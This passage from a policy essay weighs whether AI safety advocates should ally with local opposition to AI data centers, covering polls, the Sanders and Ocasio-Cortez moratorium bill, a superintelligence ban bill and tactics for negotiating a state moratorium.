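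Masley also worries that politicians will get credit for the wrong policy. Voters may see a candidate who bans data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate dangerous models. Once a state has a moratorium, legislators may feel they have dealt with AI, and a bill on frontier models will look unnecessary.

So far there is little sign that data center fights undercut safety regulation. In Annenberg's surveys, 68% of people said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that share didn't fall as opposition to data centers spread. Heatmap reported that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker moved to pause tax breaks for data centers. In July he also signed the law requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Pausing tax breaks is much milder than a moratorium, so Illinois is only a weak test.

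Companies have begun to organize against the backlash, although Masley takes the industry's low spending on that effort as a sign that it isn't very worried. OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank formed the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers (Cawley 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). A trade group, the Data Center Coalition, runs advertising campaigns in at least eight states. Companies apparently consider the opposition costly enough to fight, but they could be protecting profits rather than the pace of frontier research.

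His last practical objection is about monitoring. Outsiders can find today's few enormous training campuses partly by the heat they give off. If local opponents push companies into many smaller buildings, inspectors will have a harder time finding where training happens.

This objection is weaker if Masley is right that local bans mostly miss training sites, because those bans wouldn't scatter the sites. If bans did affect training campuses, they might both slow frontier development and make it harder to monitor, and advocates would have to weigh the two effects.

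### Staying separate

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular AI safety movement at all. He told Transformer that safety advocates' main assets are their expert credibility and the vague support most people already have for regulating AI. A badly run popular movement could damage both. Leicht also fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will stop focusing on the risk of extinction, because the demands that attract crowds don't necessarily make good policy.

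McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and organized groups will decide what the law covers, so safety advocates' concerns will be left out if they don't take part. But joining a coalition wouldn't guarantee that the law covered those concerns, and the data center campaign gives some reason for doubt. When Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, announced the July protests, she spoke of "the dangerous AI systems being built within" data centers. Yet the protest website listed the dangers as secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026).

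Some potential allies reject the safety advocates' main concern. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing in Schneier on Security, support local campaigns but call them "just a starting point". They note that when officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject an OpenAI and Oracle data center, developers sued the township and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI, tax AI computing and limit corporate money in politics. They also want campaigners to reject "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence", which they think helps companies advertise their products.

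Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes a similar split on the left. It argues against the many people there who dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps AI companies by exaggerating the technology's power. A safety group that joined a left-wing coalition against data centers might therefore have to argue with its own partners about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

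An alliance could also make AI safety a partisan cause. Nat Purser warns in Asterisk that a moratorium led by progressives could establish AI safety as a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties. Some safety advocates make the same point and add that opponents of regulation could dismiss later safety bills as environmental politics in disguise.

Opposition to data centers is rising in both parties, but faster among Democrats. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), the share of Trump voters who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 26% to 33% between January and July 2026, while the share of Harris voters rose from 33% to 53%.

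That is a sign of polarization, but Republicans haven't moved the other way. In Heatmap's May poll, 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium and 28% opposed it. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) notes that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a firm supporter of President Trump, has urged legislators to regulate data centers aggressively. Advocates could reduce the partisan risk by working with both conservative and progressive opponents of data centers.

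### Defending data centers

Safety advocates could go further and argue against local bans. Masley believes that residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually allow a data center. Purser adds that the United States loses leverage when companies build abroad. An American regulator can inspect a training site in Ohio more easily than one in Saudi Arabia.

The argument about leverage is reasonable for a national moratorium but weak for a county's refusal, because most blocked projects could move to another county. The United States would also keep some control over foreign sites through its influence on the supply of advanced chips, though Purser thinks that influence is slowly declining.

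Defending data centers would hurt safety advocates politically, since about three-quarters of voters don't want one nearby. It could also confirm suspicions that they side with AI companies. Williams (2026) already argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and talent, is too close to those companies. Masley's approach of correcting false claims without campaigning for particular projects carries less of this risk.

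### Cooperating on selected demands

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for rules on AI and other new technologies, helps residents without supporting bans. Its guides for residents and officials explain how to make developers disclose their deals, pay for infrastructure and provide enforceable local benefits (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Data Center Playbook for Local Advocates and Lawmakers*).

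Americans for Responsible Innovation says voters prefer this approach to moratoriums. In its July *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% chose "clear rules" on data centers and 23% chose to halt all new construction. If a project disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own electrical infrastructure and went through public review, 58% would let it proceed and 24% would stop it.

Heatmap's May poll did find majority support for a national halt, but it asked about a halt by itself, while ARI offered an alternative and described it attractively, with protection against higher bills and funding for public benefits. Many people apparently prefer good rules to a moratorium, and a moratorium to nothing. Advocates who want their support therefore have to know which options these people think they are choosing between.

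Disclosure is the easiest demand for AI safety advocates and data center opponents to share. Half the voters in ARI's poll were very concerned about deals that shut out the public. Dreher reports in *Alabama's Local Heroes* that a journalist who interviewed activists in the Midwest found many were angrier at their local governments than at AI companies.

Some safety advocates also propose adding clauses about AI itself to local data center bans. A county already restricting data centers would also forbid companies to offer untested AI models there. A state ballot measure could include a similar clause about frontier models. The clause might never take effect, but it would make officials, journalists and voters ask what an "untested model" is.

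Adding an AI clause to a data center ban would require little from AI safety advocates, and even a failed ballot measure can put an idea in front of millions of people. But the local opponents would bear most of the risk. Developers could challenge the AI clause in court and attack the rest of the ban along with it, particularly if federal law displaced state rules on AI. Some states, including California, also limit each ballot initiative to a single subject. Residents who only wanted to keep a noisy building out of their town might lose the ban because of a clause they didn't need.

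### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The most ambitious attempt to join the two causes is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Its sponsors called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Congress has not passed it.

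The bill opens with findings, which explain its purpose but impose no duties. Most quote AI executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance or catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Only one is about a data center. Purser thinks the real motive is general opposition to construction, because Sanders's statement about the bill began with the environment and electricity costs. But the findings suggest that fear of AI mattered at least as much to the bill's drafters.

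The bill's pause would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware directly with liquid. Purser objects that ordinary cloud data centers can meet this second test. The bill could therefore treat a building that stores a hospital's records as an AI data center.

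Under the bill, construction and upgrading of data centers could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" would stop work on half-finished buildings, which most local moratoriums leave alone. The ban on upgrades might also prevent companies from installing newer chips in existing data centers, since the definition of a data center includes its equipment and server racks. On paper, the bill would therefore close two of the main ways computing power could keep growing during a pause.

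To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly ended it and met all of the following conditions.

| Condition | Who would gain most |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | People worried about unsafe AI |
| Policies prevent job losses from AI and share its wealth | Workers |
| New data centers don't raise consumers' bills | Ratepayers |
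| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental groups |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Residents |
| They receive no government subsidy | Taxpayers |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Unions |

Only the first condition is a safety rule in the usual sense. It would create a federal review, similar to the FDA's for drugs, of whether AI products are "safe and effective" and don't threaten "the future of humanity". That is much stronger than any current American AI statute. But like any rule on releases, it wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Many safety advocates worry about those models because they might help to build their successors.

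The list gives each group a reason to support the bill, but it also makes ending the pause depend on issues other than safety. If Congress created a strict approval system for AI but did nothing about subsidies, the pause would formally remain in force. Purser calls the list a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks combining so many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium, because one Congress can't bind the next. The moratorium's conditions would matter mainly as a starting position in negotiations. Industry lobbyists would want construction to resume as soon as possible, and legislators could leave safety advocates without the approval system while keeping the popular protections on utility bills.

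The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, energy and water use, emissions, noise and jobs. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of AI chips at a site or whether a company trained frontier models there, so they would be much more informative for residents than for safety inspectors.

From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would have matching rules on safety, jobs, subsidies and union labor, so the ban could cover close allies as well as China.

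Purser thinks this would waste American influence over the chip supply by pushing domestic labor and environmental policies on unwilling partners. Long-lasting controls may also encourage other countries to develop their own chips. But Masley's doubts about local bans don't apply to the bill in the same way, because it combines a national moratorium with strict export controls, the main exception to his skepticism.

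A commenter on Purser's article in Asterisk defends the bill as a way to build a coalition. People worried about electricity bills or jobs may listen to warnings about advanced AI from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The commenter compares this to the campaign for more housing, which includes libertarians and socialists who agree on little else. But housing campaigners all want more homes. Someone who wants cheaper electricity and someone who wants to prevent superintelligence may stop cooperating as soon as a company offers to pay for its own power plant.

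Purser would rather have Congress regulate AI directly. She suggests mandatory evaluations of frontier models by a stronger government institute, separate chip export controls, and protection for whistleblowers. None of these requires a moratorium on construction.

### From data centers to superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill regulates AI itself rather than data centers, as Purser recommended, but its ban goes much further than her proposals. It had not become law by early December.

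Sanders thus moved from data centers to superintelligence within six months. Safety advocates seem to have influenced him directly, rather than through the data center campaign. According to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping superintelligence, in February, a month before he announced the data center bill. The data center fight may still have given him a larger audience.

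The November elections are also ambiguous. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell how many of those voters wanted rules on AI models. Voters rejected data centers in nearly all of the local ballot measures, but those measures weren't about AI safety.

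All 11 candidates whom the groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed with populist spending on AI lost their races, according to Gage. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and groups often choose opponents who already look weak, so some of the 11 would probably have lost anyway. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis in the newsletter Transformer, AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it.

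Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If that bill advances with the votes of members who won by campaigning against data centers, safety advocates will have better evidence that the alliance works. As of early December, the fight had helped produce bills and friendly candidates but no federal safety law.

### Negotiating over a state moratorium

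Suppose a state legislature is considering a one-year moratorium on data centers above 50 megawatts. Residents' groups want lower bills, less noise and an end to secret deals. A safety group wants to know where companies train frontier models and wants the state to require independent audits of those companies.

Because the pause itself would barely delay frontier AI, the safety group should judge the deal by what else it gets.

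A safety group could help pay for local campaigns. The median campaign in Evitable's report was trying to raise $8,000, so $80,000 could fund ten of that size. Climate donors are already paying for such work. The Climate Emergency Fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups campaigning on data centers and AI, according to Common Dreams (2026). The safety group could also supply engineers to check a developer's claims about power use, and it could correct the campaigns' weak statistics before a company's lawyers found them. If it had contacts in both parties, it could seek votes that residents couldn't get by themselves.

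The safety group could first ask for data center disclosure rules to include the number and type of AI chips at each site. California's AB 1577, a bill that the AI Now Institute recommends as a model, would require data centers to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and on-site power generation every month, but energy use alone doesn't show how much computing a site does. Companies could report the chip information confidentially to the state to protect trade secrets.

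Next, the group could ask residents' leaders to support a separate bill requiring audits of frontier developers, like the one in Illinois. Keeping the bills separate would protect the moratorium if a court struck down the AI rules. But the leaders could more easily abandon a separate bill, so the group should ask them to endorse it publicly before the vote on the moratorium.

How much the safety group could demand depends on how many votes its demands would lose. Say the moratorium needs 51 votes in a 100-member chamber and has 47. The safety group persuades six more legislators who care about AI, which brings the total to 53. If adding the chip disclosure rule loses one vote, the moratorium still passes with 52. If the group insists on state approval for every frontier model and that loses five votes, the total falls to 48 and the moratorium fails.

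ARI's poll suggests that many residents may be satisfied once a developer offers to pay for its own grid equipment and reduce the noise. They would then have less reason to hold out for rules on AI models. The safety group should therefore try to get its disclosure rule into the bill that begins the moratorium, instead of accepting a promise to discuss AI when the moratorium ends.

The residents' groups might still refuse. They have been winning most of their ballot measures without help from safety advocates, and being associated with warnings about superintelligence could lose them support. A safety group that wants their help will probably have to start by offering its own and asking for very little.
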